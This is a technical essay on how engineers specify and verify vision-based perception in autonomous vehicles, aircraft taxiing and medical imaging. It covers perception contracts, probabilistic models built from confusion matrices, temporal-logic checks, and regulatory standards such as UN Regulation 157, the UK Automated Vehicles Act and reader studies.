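If nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like, engineers can't write down what a specification network should output either. Geng, Wang and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem: engineers use machine learning because they have no specification, then need one to verify the result. Defenders of learned specifications can reply that the specification network is simpler than the classifier, that it makes different mistakes, or that engineers can measure how good it is.

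To assess these replies, it helps to work out what a proof would imply. Suppose a tool has proved that

for every image x, if h(x) = "pedestrian", then f(x) = "pedestrian".

To pass, f can miss only pedestrians that h also misses, but it must also repeat every false alarm that h gives. If h mistakes a bronze statue for a pedestrian, f must make the same mistake.

This limits how simple h can be. A network that recognises one concept is easier to test than one that drives a car, and many manufacturers could share it. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* suggests that regulators could supply such networks. But if h is less accurate than f, f may fail verification because it correctly rejects h's false alarms. Engineers can make h answer "pedestrian" only when it is very confident, but then it misses more pedestrians and the proof covers fewer of them. Some second networks also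 aren't simple. CLIP, for example, is much larger than the classifier it helped to check.

The reply about different mistakes is partly right, because any pedestrian that h finds and f misses is a counterexample. The more the two networks' mistakes differ, the more of f's faults the tool can expose. Suppose each network misses 1% of pedestrians. If these misses are unrelated, h finds 99% of the pedestrians that f misses. But suppose 0.5% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, and both networks miss all of them because neither training set included any. The tool then cannot detect half of f's misses. Even if engineers corrected every fault it found and completed the proof, f would still miss every wheelchair user.

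Xie, Kersting and Neider recommend training h on different data, and preferably with a different design. This is good advice, but it isn't a guarantee, because two different datasets can easily omit the same people. Many pedestrian datasets, for example, omit wheelchair users.

Sharing internal values with the network under test is even worse than sharing data. The h in the Audi study reads the network's late layers. If the earlier layers have lost the difference between a bend and a straight road, h can't recover it. The linear map from ResNet18 to CLIP has the same weakness. Mangal and colleagues show a picture of a plane that ResNet18 labels "ship". CLIP correctly labels it "plane" when it processes the picture directly, but "ship" when it gets ResNet18's values through the map.

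Statistical validation is the most convincing reply, but its benefit is easy to overstate. If h finds the pedestrian in each of 3,000 new images, we can be 95% confident that it misses at most 0.1% of pedestrians, and the proof extends this bound to f. But f must have found those 3,000 pedestrians too, so testing f directly would have given the same bound without a proof.

The advantage over direct testing comes when the manufacturer retrains f, because it can verify each new version against the same h without new human labels. The bound holds for every version that passes, however many there are, whereas reusing the same images to test many versions directly would weaken the bound.

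The bound still applies only to the kind of images in the sample. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) deals with this by describing perception errors with confidence intervals and computing a safety guarantee from them. If data from a new environment suggest the intervals are no longer valid, the method weakens the guarantee.

### Stronger models as judges

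Multimodal models, which accept both pictures and text, have improved greatly since CLIP, and the best now make mistakes similar to people's on silhouettes. They would probably make better specification networks, but to prove something about f and h, the verification tool must analyse both. Even the best tools fail on many problems involving small vision transformers, and the leading multimodal models are vastly larger.

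Recent work therefore tends to use these models to write rules or reports, and to check a narrower property. In *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026), a model generates a report with findings and a conclusion from a medical image. GPT-5.2 translates clinical guidelines into logical rules, clinicians correct them, and a program checks whether the conclusion follows from the findings. This guarantees that the report is consistent, but a report can still pass if the model misses fluid around a lung and includes neither the finding nor the diagnosis.

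In *Think-Verify-Revise* (2026), a multimodal model proposes logical rules about pictures, and a separate image network supplies the values needed to check them. Using separate models makes shared mistakes less likely, but the check is only as good as the image network's object recognition. *Fighting AI with AI* (2025) and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) propose using large general-purpose models more broadly to check safety-critical systems.

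A strong model could also replace human labellers in a statistical test, which would make it affordable to label millions of road images. But the model's mistakes would become label errors, which limit what the test can show no matter how many images the model labels. People would still have to label a random sample to estimate how common these errors are, and label a new sample whenever the cameras or the roads change.

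## Specifying the whole system instead of its perception

A proof that uses a second network as its condition still depends on that network matching human perception. To avoid this, Seshia and colleagues suggest that if a problem is too hard, "perhaps we should change the problem". They would state precisely what the whole vehicle must do and leave the classifier without a specification.

### A formula for keeping a distance

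For an emergency brake, Seshia and colleagues write the requirement as

G[AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ].

AV is the autonomous vehicle, x_AV is its position, x_env is the position of an object in its environment, and Δ is the minimum safe distance. The arrow means "implies", and G means "globally", or at every moment. The formula means that at every moment, if the vehicle is moving, it is more than Δ away from the object.

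The formula is written in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about quantities that change over time. Software can check the formula against a recording of positions and speeds, and compute by how much the car met or missed the requirement. If Δ is 2 metres and the closest the car comes to anything while moving is 2.6 metres, the margin is 0.6 metres.

The formula doesn't refer to a camera, a network or a label, so it stays the same when engineers replace the classifier. But it is only a partial specification, because a car that never moves satisfies it, and so does one that brakes hard for every shadow. To rule out needless braking, engineers could add a second formula, such as G[braking hard ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) < 20 metres]. The first formula also needs assumptions about how pedestrians behave.

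### Working backwards to perception

Engineers still need to know how good the classifier has to be. They can derive this from the vehicle's requirement P through assume-guarantee reasoning, which splits a proof in two:

1. If perception satisfies an assumption A, the vehicle satisfies P.
2. Perception satisfies A.

The first part involves only the controller and the vehicle's motion, which engineers can describe with equations. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) computes the weakest assumption A about perception that makes this part true, so that A doesn't restrict the system unnecessarily. The method first checks that the vehicle would be safe with perfect perception, since no assumption about perception can make a bad controller safe.

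For example, suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 6.25 metres to stop. With Δ = 2 metres, it has to start braking at least 8.25 metres from a pedestrian. It processes 20 frames a second and so moves half a metre per frame. The controller brakes fully when the estimated distance is 12 metres or less, and then keeps braking until the car stops. If the car isn't braking yet, the requirements on the estimate are:

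- If the true distance is between 8.25 and 8.75 metres, the estimate must be at most 12 metres, because the next frame would come too late.
- If the true distance is 20 metres or more, the estimate must be above 12 metres, or the car brakes needlessly.
- At any distance in between, every estimate is acceptable.

Even at the last moment, the network can overestimate the distance by 3.25 metres without causing a violation. A complete miss at 15 metres is also harmless if a later frame triggers the brake in time.

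*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) calls such a condition a perception contract. The contract specifies which state estimates are acceptable for each true state. An estimate is acceptable if the vehicle can act on it and stay within a set of states that engineers have proved safe. A car in the middle of its lane can tolerate a larger error than one at the edge. The idea builds on *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues), which constructs approximations of perception from safety requirements, data and an analysis of the control software.

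To find a contract, a learning program proposes a logical formula that fits the network's estimates on a set of images with known true values. A verification engine then checks whether every pair that the formula allows keeps the vehicle safe. If not, the engine returns a counterexample and the learning program proposes another formula. Astorga and colleagues did this for an electric vehicle that follows a lane and a farm robot that follows rows of crops. A contract also makes tests more informative. An error that is harmless on a dry road may violate the contract because it would cause an accident on a wet one.

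The second part of the argument, that the network meets its contract, is the weak point. Astorga and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove it, because there is no formal specification of which images correspond to which true state, so they test it instead. Engineers therefore still lack a definition of what people see, but they now need much less from perception than perfect agreement. "You don't need perfect perception," the roboticist Luca Carlone said in Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*.

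Contracts can also show the conditions in which a system is safe. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies a landing aircraft and a drone flying through gates, and finds that a low sun can make such a system unsafe. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for safe conditions. Its program shrinks the permitted range of lighting and weather until it can prove that an aircraft starting 2.3 kilometres from its touchdown point converges to within 3.6 metres of its intended path. The program found such ranges for a simulator and for Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports.

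Their proof assumes that the contract covers the network's estimate in every permitted state and environment, but the sampling method shows, with high confidence, only that it does so in at least a chosen share of cases. The gap matters because an aircraft relies on many estimates during one landing.

### A case study: guiding an aircraft along a taxiway

A contract guarantees nothing about the system if the network sometimes violates it. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) instead calculates how likely the whole system is to fail, given how often the network makes each kind of mistake. The paper applies this method to an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. The system's network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle relative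 to it. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and 35 degrees of its direction.

They divided the distance into five ranges and the angle into three. Then they ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and counted its answers in a confusion matrix, a table of true against estimated values. For the angle, the matrix was:

| True direction | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
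|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each row by its total gives probabilities. When the aircraft points straight ahead, TaxiNet is correct with probability 4,748/7,035 ≈ 67% and wrongly outputs "left" with probability 30%. These probabilities replace the camera and the network in the model, so the model's size doesn't depend on the number of weights in the network.

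At each step, the model draws an estimate at random from the row for the true state, the controller chooses to go straight, left or right, and the aircraft moves to its next state. Suppose the aircraft is on the line and pointing straight, but TaxiNet reports "left". The controller steers right to compensate. If the next estimate is correct, the controller steers back and nothing bad happens. If TaxiNet reports "left" again, the controller may steer right a second time and turn the aircraft past the 35-degree limit. The program PRISM adds up the probabilities of all such sequences.

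Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent draws from a distribution that stays the same in use. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, show how much can go wrong with that. They separated bright images from dark ones and found that TaxiNet estimated the angle correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They then built one model for each kind of lighting and computed the probability of a failure within 40 steps. The aircraft starts on the line and pointing straight with a probability of at least 90%, and otherwise starts in the least favourable state:

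| Lighting in the first 20 steps | Lighting in the last 20 steps | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Drawn anew at every step | Drawn anew at every step | 30.7% |

The last row uses a single confusion matrix for all the images. This matrix treats darkness as if it could change from one frame to the next, although a dark taxiway stays dark. The resulting 30.7% is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one.

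The first row supports the claim that many errors are harmless. At an error rate of 9%, TaxiNet would misjudge the angle three or four times in 40 steps, yet the aircraft fails in at most 3% of runs. A requirement on the classifier's accuracy on single images would not account for this.

Watson and colleagues can also bound the risk when nobody knows the order of bright and dark stretches. From suitable starting conditions, the probability of failure over k stretches of 20 steps is at most 1 − (1 − 0.306)ᵏ. After five stretches the bound is already 84%, which is valid but of little practical use. They warn readers to take the error probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the model of the aircraft is coarse. The comparison between rows is more trustworthy than any single number.

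Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried a safeguard, a set of rules that checks TaxiNet's internal values and rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. After a rejection, the camera takes another image, and the system aborts after a fixed number of rejections in a row. The rules accepted 82% of the images, and TaxiNet's accuracy for the angle was 76% on these and 70% on all images. In the model, each new image has the same 18% chance of rejection, so the probability of ten rejections in a row is only about 3 in 100 million. On a real taxiway, ten in a row may well be more likely, because whatever caused the first rejection could also affect the images that follow.

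### Five chances to see a pedestrian

The same problem arises with the emergency brake. Suppose its network misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames, and the car stops in time if the network detects the pedestrian in at least one of five frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing all five is

0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003,

or about 3 in 10 million. If they are fully correlated, the network misses either all five frames or none, and the probability stays at 5%. The two results differ by a factor of 160,000, although the miss rate per frame is the same.

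Even a small shared cause of misses removes most of the benefit. Suppose the network never detects 1% of pedestrians, perhaps because they wear dark clothes at night, and misses the others independently in about 4% of frames. The miss rate per frame is again about 5%, but the network now misses 1% of pedestrians in all five frames, and more frames of the same scene would hardly help.

Engineers therefore have to test whole encounters, as Pai requires for taxi operations. SMIRK's target for five-frame sequences helps because it limits complete misses to 1% of sequences, however correlated the network's errors are. Directly confirming the figure of 3 in 10 million would take about 10 million independent encounters without a complete miss.

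### An emergency brake in a simulator

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, compared a calculated crash risk with crashes in the driving simulator CARLA. The simulated car approaches a parked Toyota Prius and uses the network YOLO11 to detect it. The controller chooses between no braking, light braking and full braking, and the car must stop more than 5 metres away.

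To measure the network, they drove the car towards the Prius 500 times at a constant 6 metres per second and collected 181,000 detection results. They divided the distance into intervals and computed an exact binomial confidence interval for the detection probability in each. Because the network may do better at the near end of a distance interval than at the far end, they fitted a smooth curve to all the data and widened each confidence interval by the amount the curve changes across that distance interval.

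They then ran the complete system 500 times, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. It crashed 330 times, so the probability of a safe stop was about 34%, with a 95% confidence interval of 30–38%. For every width of distance interval they tried, their model's range of safety probabilities contained this whole confidence interval. The range from a simpler model that used the plain detection rates, as earlier work had done, never contained the true probability. Without the extra widening, the method worked only for narrow distance intervals.

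The result is encouraging, but the method's guarantee depends on assumptions that video is likely to violate. In the model, the chance of detection depends only on the car's current state, so a miss in one frame doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. The binomial intervals also treat the 181,000 results as independent, although each run contributed about 362 of them. The widening may have been large enough to cover these errors in this experiment, but another obstacle or kind of weather could produce stronger correlations.

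### Correcting perception while driving

A car on the road has no access to its true state, so it can't check directly whether an estimate satisfies a perception contract. It can instead use the contract in reverse to work out which true states could have produced the estimate. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a program to return a set of values that contains the true value with high probability. A small drone that used these sets landed safely on its pad, while a version without them failed.

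Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, applied the idea to a simulated car that follows another car and keeps to its lane. For each estimate, their program produces a set of possible states, and the controller acts as if the most dangerous one were true. For example, if the car ahead could be between 12 and 20 metres away, the controller uses 12 metres. They proved that this keeps the car safe if the set always contains the true state and if any action that is safe in the most dangerous state is also safe in the others.

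They tested three road shapes, three controllers and six kinds of weather, five of them deliberately extreme. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54 combinations. With the actual networks, it was safe only in the nine with clear skies. The correction made the car safe in 33 of the other 45, and the journeys took only 2.8% longer on average. In the remaining 12, the set did not always contain the true state. On test data, it contained the true state 91.2% of the time, which is high for a single estimate but not for a drive that depends on many.

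*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) surveys other programs that monitor perception while a system is running.

### Checking detections over time

Temporal logic can also describe the detector's own output, which lets software look for errors without human labels. Spatio-temporal perception logic is a language for this purpose. Its formulas can refer to the objects that a detector reports in each frame, to their labels and confidence scores, and to the position and overlap of their boxes. One requirement might be:

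G[for every "pedestrian" box that is not near the edge of the frame, the next frame has a "pedestrian" box that covers at least half of the same area].

Here G ranges over frames instead of moments in the car's journey. The requirement states precisely the common-sense idea that people don't vanish, much like the consistency checks that developers write by hand as model assertions. Because the language has a formal meaning, one program can check any requirement written in it on any recording.

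Such a check finds the errors that matter least for a brake that has several chances to detect a pedestrian. If a pedestrian stays in view for a minute at 20 frames a second, a detector that independently misses 5% of frames would violate the requirement about 57 times. Yet a brake that needs only one detection in five frames would almost never fail. A detector that misses the same 5% of pedestrians in every frame never violates the requirement, because it never reports those pedestrians. Persistent false detections also pass. Developers can use these logics to find unstable detections with little effort, but they need some other source of truth to discover misses that are correlated across frames.

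### What counts as an object

Engineers have to decide what x_env refers to before they can check the distance formula. If it covers everything solid, the car has to stop for a drifting plastic bag. If it covers only people and vehicles, checking the formula requires telling them apart from everything else, which brings back the original problem. Engineers also can't easily use one Δ for all objects, because a car can safely pass a parked van at half a metre but shouldn't pass a child that closely.

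SMIRK's top requirement, for example, is about the whole car but still contains the word "pedestrian", so specifying the car instead of the classifier has not removed the concept.

A laser scanner can measure the distance to a surface without recognising what the surface belongs to. Seshia and colleagues point out that the requirement to keep a certain distance determines which sensors a vehicle needs to check its own compliance. This specification has an advantage over f(x) = O(x) on a test track, where engineers can establish whether the car violated the formula without asking anyone to label an image, because they know where they placed the dummy pedestrian.

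In traffic, the measurement helps only if the car uses it independently of the network. Miao and colleagues' simulated car had a depth camera, but it combined the depth measurements with the vehicle positions that a network found in the image. When the network found no vehicle, the system had no position at which to read a distance. A separate rule to brake for any large obstacle in the car's path would avoid this dependence but would cause some unnecessary stops.

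### When perception is the whole product

The proposal assumes a larger system whose behaviour engineers can describe. Seshia and colleagues recognise that a network is sometimes the entire system, and give the example of one that decides on loan applications. Photo search is a clearer example for vision. A person who types "dog" expects pictures of dogs, so the requirement on the whole product is the same as the requirement on its classifier, and engineers can't replace it with a requirement on distance or speed.

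A program that reads X-rays is a less obvious case, because its output affects what happens to a patient. A hospital could try to specify the outcome instead, for example that no patient with a treatable tumour goes untreated. Biopsies and later illness provide evidence about this that doesn't depend on how anyone read the image. But that evidence may take years to arrive, and the outcome also depends on doctors, treatments and whether patients return. Nobody has equations for these factors comparable to those for a braking car, so engineers can't work backwards from the outcome to the errors the program can be allowed to make.

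## How regulators write human-level requirements for driving and medical imaging

Manufacturers are already asking regulators to approve products, so regulators have to set requirements before anyone has defined what people see. For driving, they describe a competent human driver, usually in words and in one case also in numbers. For medical imaging, they usually rely on studies that compare the system with clinicians on patients whose diagnosis is known.

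### A human driver with a reaction time

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the numbers for automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The first version took effect in January 2021, and the treaty record, United Nations (2020), lists 57 parties.

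A system must be free of "unreasonable risk", which means that the overall risk may not be higher than with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". It must also not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. An annex to the regulation defines what is preventable using a simulation of a competent and careful driver in three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead leaves the lane, or the car ahead suddenly brakes. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the system must avoid it too.

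The annex offers two models of this driver as guidance:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to evaluate the risk | 0.4 seconds | none |
| Delay before braking starts | 0.75 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Hardest braking | 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) | 6 m/s² |
| Time to reach it | 0.6 seconds | about 0.5 seconds |
| Gentle braking | no | up to 4 m/s² |

In model 1, the driver notices a cut-in when the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, and considers it dangerous if a collision is at most two seconds away. The driver keeps going at the same speed for 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.15 seconds and then brakes. If the gap is closing at v metres per second, the driver needs

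1.15v + (0.6v − 0.46) + (v − 2.28)²/15.2 metres.

The three terms are how far the car gains on the other one before braking, while the braking force builds up, and under full braking. At v = 6 (about 22 km/h), they total 6.9 + 3.1 + 0.9 ≈ 11 metres. A car that cuts in is therefore a preventable hazard at 11.5 metres ahead but not at 10.

A computer that starts braking after half a second would need only about 7 metres. According to the annex, systems may prevent some collisions that people can't. The regulation also requires a system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid, so the human model is only a minimum.

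The driver in model 2 anticipates trouble. The software calculates how far the gap has fallen below the distance needed for comfortable braking, and brakes in proportion, at up to 4 m/s². If the situation becomes critical, the braking rises towards 6 m/s².

It is doubtful whether either model deserves the name "competent and careful". *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* applied both to 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in. One of the models generally braked later than the human drivers had, and it crashed in three cases. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because a collection of near-crashes contains only events in which the human driver avoided a crash. Still, a regulator relying on that model would excuse a system for collisions that real drivers avoided.

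### The simulated driver never overlooks anything

Both models describe how fast a person reacts to a hazard, but not how often a person fails to see one. In model 1, the 0.4 seconds start as soon as the other car has moved far enough sideways, even if the sun is in the driver's eyes. Engineers can add lighting to the description of a scenario, but the standard parameters don't include the probability that the driver misses the hazard.

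The model therefore limits how long perception can take but not its error rate. At 20 frames a second, 1.15 seconds is 23 frames, so a system that matches the simulated driver has at most 23 chances to detect the other car, and fewer if its computer and brakes also need time.

The regulation has some separate requirements for perception. The system must detect objects at least 46 metres ahead if its top speed is 60 km/h, and 150 metres ahead if it is 130 km/h. Stopping from 130 km/h at 5 m/s² takes 130 metres, which leaves about half a second to react. Inspectors check this detection range on a test track. The regulation defines it as the distance at which the system can "reliably recognise a target", but does not quantify "reliably". A single perception error also should not create a hazard, but the regulation sets no limit on how many errors are acceptable.

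Pedestrians can end up on roads that ban them. When the car is travelling at up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at no more than 5 km/h. The regulation's main list of definitions covers 33 terms, but not "pedestrian". As with the distance formula, this omission causes no problems on a test track.

### Careful and competent in British law

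Section 2 of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make such vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without such vehicles.

The draft principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), published in June, set the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, not higher. The department argues that this is already above the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Evidence that a company has fewer crashes than the general population is therefore not enough to show that it meets the standard.

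Nobody who responded to an earlier call for evidence clearly defined "careful and competent". They mostly listed behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The ten draft principles do the same, and one is that vehicles should "predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively". The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard for lane keeping systems, based on a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

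The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Trials in Great Britain are too small to produce statistically significant results, the same problem Kalra and Paddock identified for deaths. Collision figures are also available only after the vehicles are on the road, too late to inform the decision to authorise them.

These are good reasons, but the alternative depends on the department's assumption that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers in the assessment, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. A car could behave perfectly in every test and still fail to recognise wheelchair users, if no test included one. This would at least violate another of the principles, under which manufacturers should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to a group of road users.

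The principles are not yet final. In October 2026, the trade association techUK reported that the department would analyse the responses and that Parliament would have to approve the final statement. techUK also supported the choice to specify behaviours rather than numbers in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*.

### The UN's rules for all automated driving

Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping systems. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum voted on identical rules under two treaties. Parties to the 1958 treaty recognise one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no such recognition.

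The rules were not yet in force in early December 2026. Under the 1958 agreement, countries have six months to object from the date of the notice, which the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

The rules require automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", but only as a general concept. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which reproduces reports of the negotiations, records that the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its written argument that the system is safe, and monitoring after the sale.

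Manufacturers will also have a lot of freedom in choosing which human driver to compare their cars with. Under a proposed text for the official guidance (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*), they would explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do. They could use a simulated driver, a list of behaviours or both, and none of these approaches counts as better than the others. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same requirement by comparing their cars with quite different drivers. The forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027 at the earliest, according to the timetable in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so the rules will probably take effect before the guidance is adopted.

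### Reader studies

In a reader study, several clinicians and the system examine the same images, and researchers compare their diagnoses with a reference diagnosis. For a suspected tumour, the reference is usually a biopsy. Patients who had no biopsy count as healthy if no cancer appears during several years of follow-up.

The researchers then test whether the system is non-inferior, meaning not worse than the clinicians by more than a margin M. They have to fix M before they see the results, since otherwise they could choose one that the system happens to meet. Let d be the system's measured accuracy minus the clinicians', and SE the standard error of d. The system passes if

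d − 1.96 × SE > −M.

The left side is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference.

For example, take 400 patients with confirmed cancer and a margin of five percentage points. A radiologist finds 360 of the cancers (90%) and the system finds 356 (89%). The radiologist found 20 that the system missed, and the system found 16 that the radiologist missed. Then d = −0.01, and because both examined the same patients, the standard error depends only on the cases where they differ:

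SE = √(20 + 16 − (20 − 16)²/400) / 400 ≈ 0.015.

The lower end is −0.01 − 1.96 × 0.015 ≈ −0.039, which is above −0.05, so the system passes. With 100 patients and the same percentages, the lower end would be about −0.069 and the system would fail. A smaller study makes it harder to pass, as it should. The margin also defines a small acceptable loss, which the requirements of Hu and colleagues lacked.

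The result in the example applies to only one radiologist. To generalize to radiologists as a group, researchers must test several and include the differences between them in SE. Suppose they test ten, and radiologists' detection rates vary with a standard deviation of five points. The choice of radiologists then adds an uncertainty of 5/√10 ≈ 1.6 points. If the uncertainty from the choice of patients stays at 1.5 points, the combined standard error is about 2.2 points, the lower end falls to about −0.053, and the system narrowly fails.

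A system that labels every patient as having cancer would pass a test that measured only detection rates, so the study also has to count false alarms. Many studies combine the two in the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the system scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The choice of the margin M is a medical judgement. With a margin of five percentage points, a system that really misses four more cancers in every hundred can pass if the study is large enough. Losses can also add up if each new system only has to be non-inferior to the previous one.

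### Prostate cancer on MRI scans

Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2024) ran a large study of this kind, *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists in Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI (PI-CAI)*. They collected 10,207 scans from 9,129 patients and kept 1,000 of the scans for testing. They compared an AI system with 62 radiologists from 20 countries on 400 of the test scans. The reference diagnoses came from biopsies and other tissue samples, or from at least three years of follow-up. The non-inferiority margin was 0.05 in AUC.

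The system's AUC was 0.91 and the radiologists' was 0.86. The lower end of the confidence interval for the difference was +0.02, so the system was better than the radiologists, not merely non-inferior. At the radiologists' average detection rate of 89.4%, it gave about half as many false alarms as they did.

The researchers also compared the system with the original readings of all 1,000 scans, which radiologists had made while treating the patients. In this comparison, the system no longer had an advantage. Both detected 96.1% of the cancers, and the system correctly cleared 68.9% of the patients without significant cancer, compared with 69.0% for the original readings. The original readings are a tougher benchmark because radiologists in a hospital can consult colleagues and the patient's history. The reference diagnosis may also favour these readings a little, because they influenced who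 had a biopsy. Whether a system is "as good as a radiologist" therefore depends on the radiologist's working conditions, just as "as good as a person" depended on viewing time in the silhouette experiments.

Results from a reader study may not apply to screening, where cancer is much rarer. Suppose a system detects 90% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy patients. If half the patients in the study have cancer, 90% of the system's alarms are correct. If one in 200 patients at screening has cancer, only about 4% of its alarms are correct.

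US regulations for software that helps radiologists detect and diagnose disease also require the manufacturer to test whether radiologists do better with the software. The test has to include enough cases from important groups of patients, which helps prevent a good average from hiding poor results for one group.

### A benchmark or a target

In a reader study, the correct answer is whether the patient has cancer, and the clinicians only determine how often the system has to be right. Missing a tumour that a biopsy finds counts as an error even if every radiologist missed it too, so the system gains nothing by copying human mistakes. This makes the specification problem easier than requiring f(x) = O(x), although engineers still have to rely on a sample of patients.

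A biopsy needle can miss a tumour, and pathologists sometimes disagree about a sample. For many conditions there is no comparable test, or doctors can't justify doing it on healthy people. Researchers then have to use the majority opinion of an expert panel as the reference, which makes human judgement the target again. If a system correctly detects something the panel missed, that detection counts as an error.

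Whether a car hit something also doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But serious collisions are too rare to count before approval, whereas a hospital can collect hundreds of confirmed cancers from its archives. Driving regulators therefore compare a system's behaviour with that of an imagined good driver. For the emergency brake, engineers could borrow the method from medicine by showing drivers and the network the same recorded scenes, and using a laser scanner and later frames to establish who was there. That would measure how often careful people overlook a pedestrian, a mistake the simulated driver in Regulation 157 never makes.

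### Requirements for a learned component

Two other documents deal with the trained network itself. ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Developers start from the vehicle's safety requirements and derive measurable requirements for the AI component under stated conditions of use. SMIRK's limit of 7% missed pedestrians within 50 metres is one such requirement. Developers also write requirements for the training and test data, present evidence that the component meets its requirements, and keep checking the component after the vehicle is sold. The document lets developers set the acceptable error rate, but they have to justify it.

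The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published similar guidance for aircraft in 2024. Applicants describe the conditions in which the component will operate, and show that their data are complete and representative for those conditions. For a network that recognises runways, the conditions might include the distance, the angle of approach and the light. Applicants also have to check the labels, test how stable the network's output is when its input changes slightly, and give a quantified guarantee of its performance on new data.

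Statistical bounds and robustness proofs can both serve as evidence here. Neither document requires anyone to define a runway or a pedestrian in terms of pixels. People still supply their knowledge of what these look like when they label the data, so a labeling error is also an error in the requirement.
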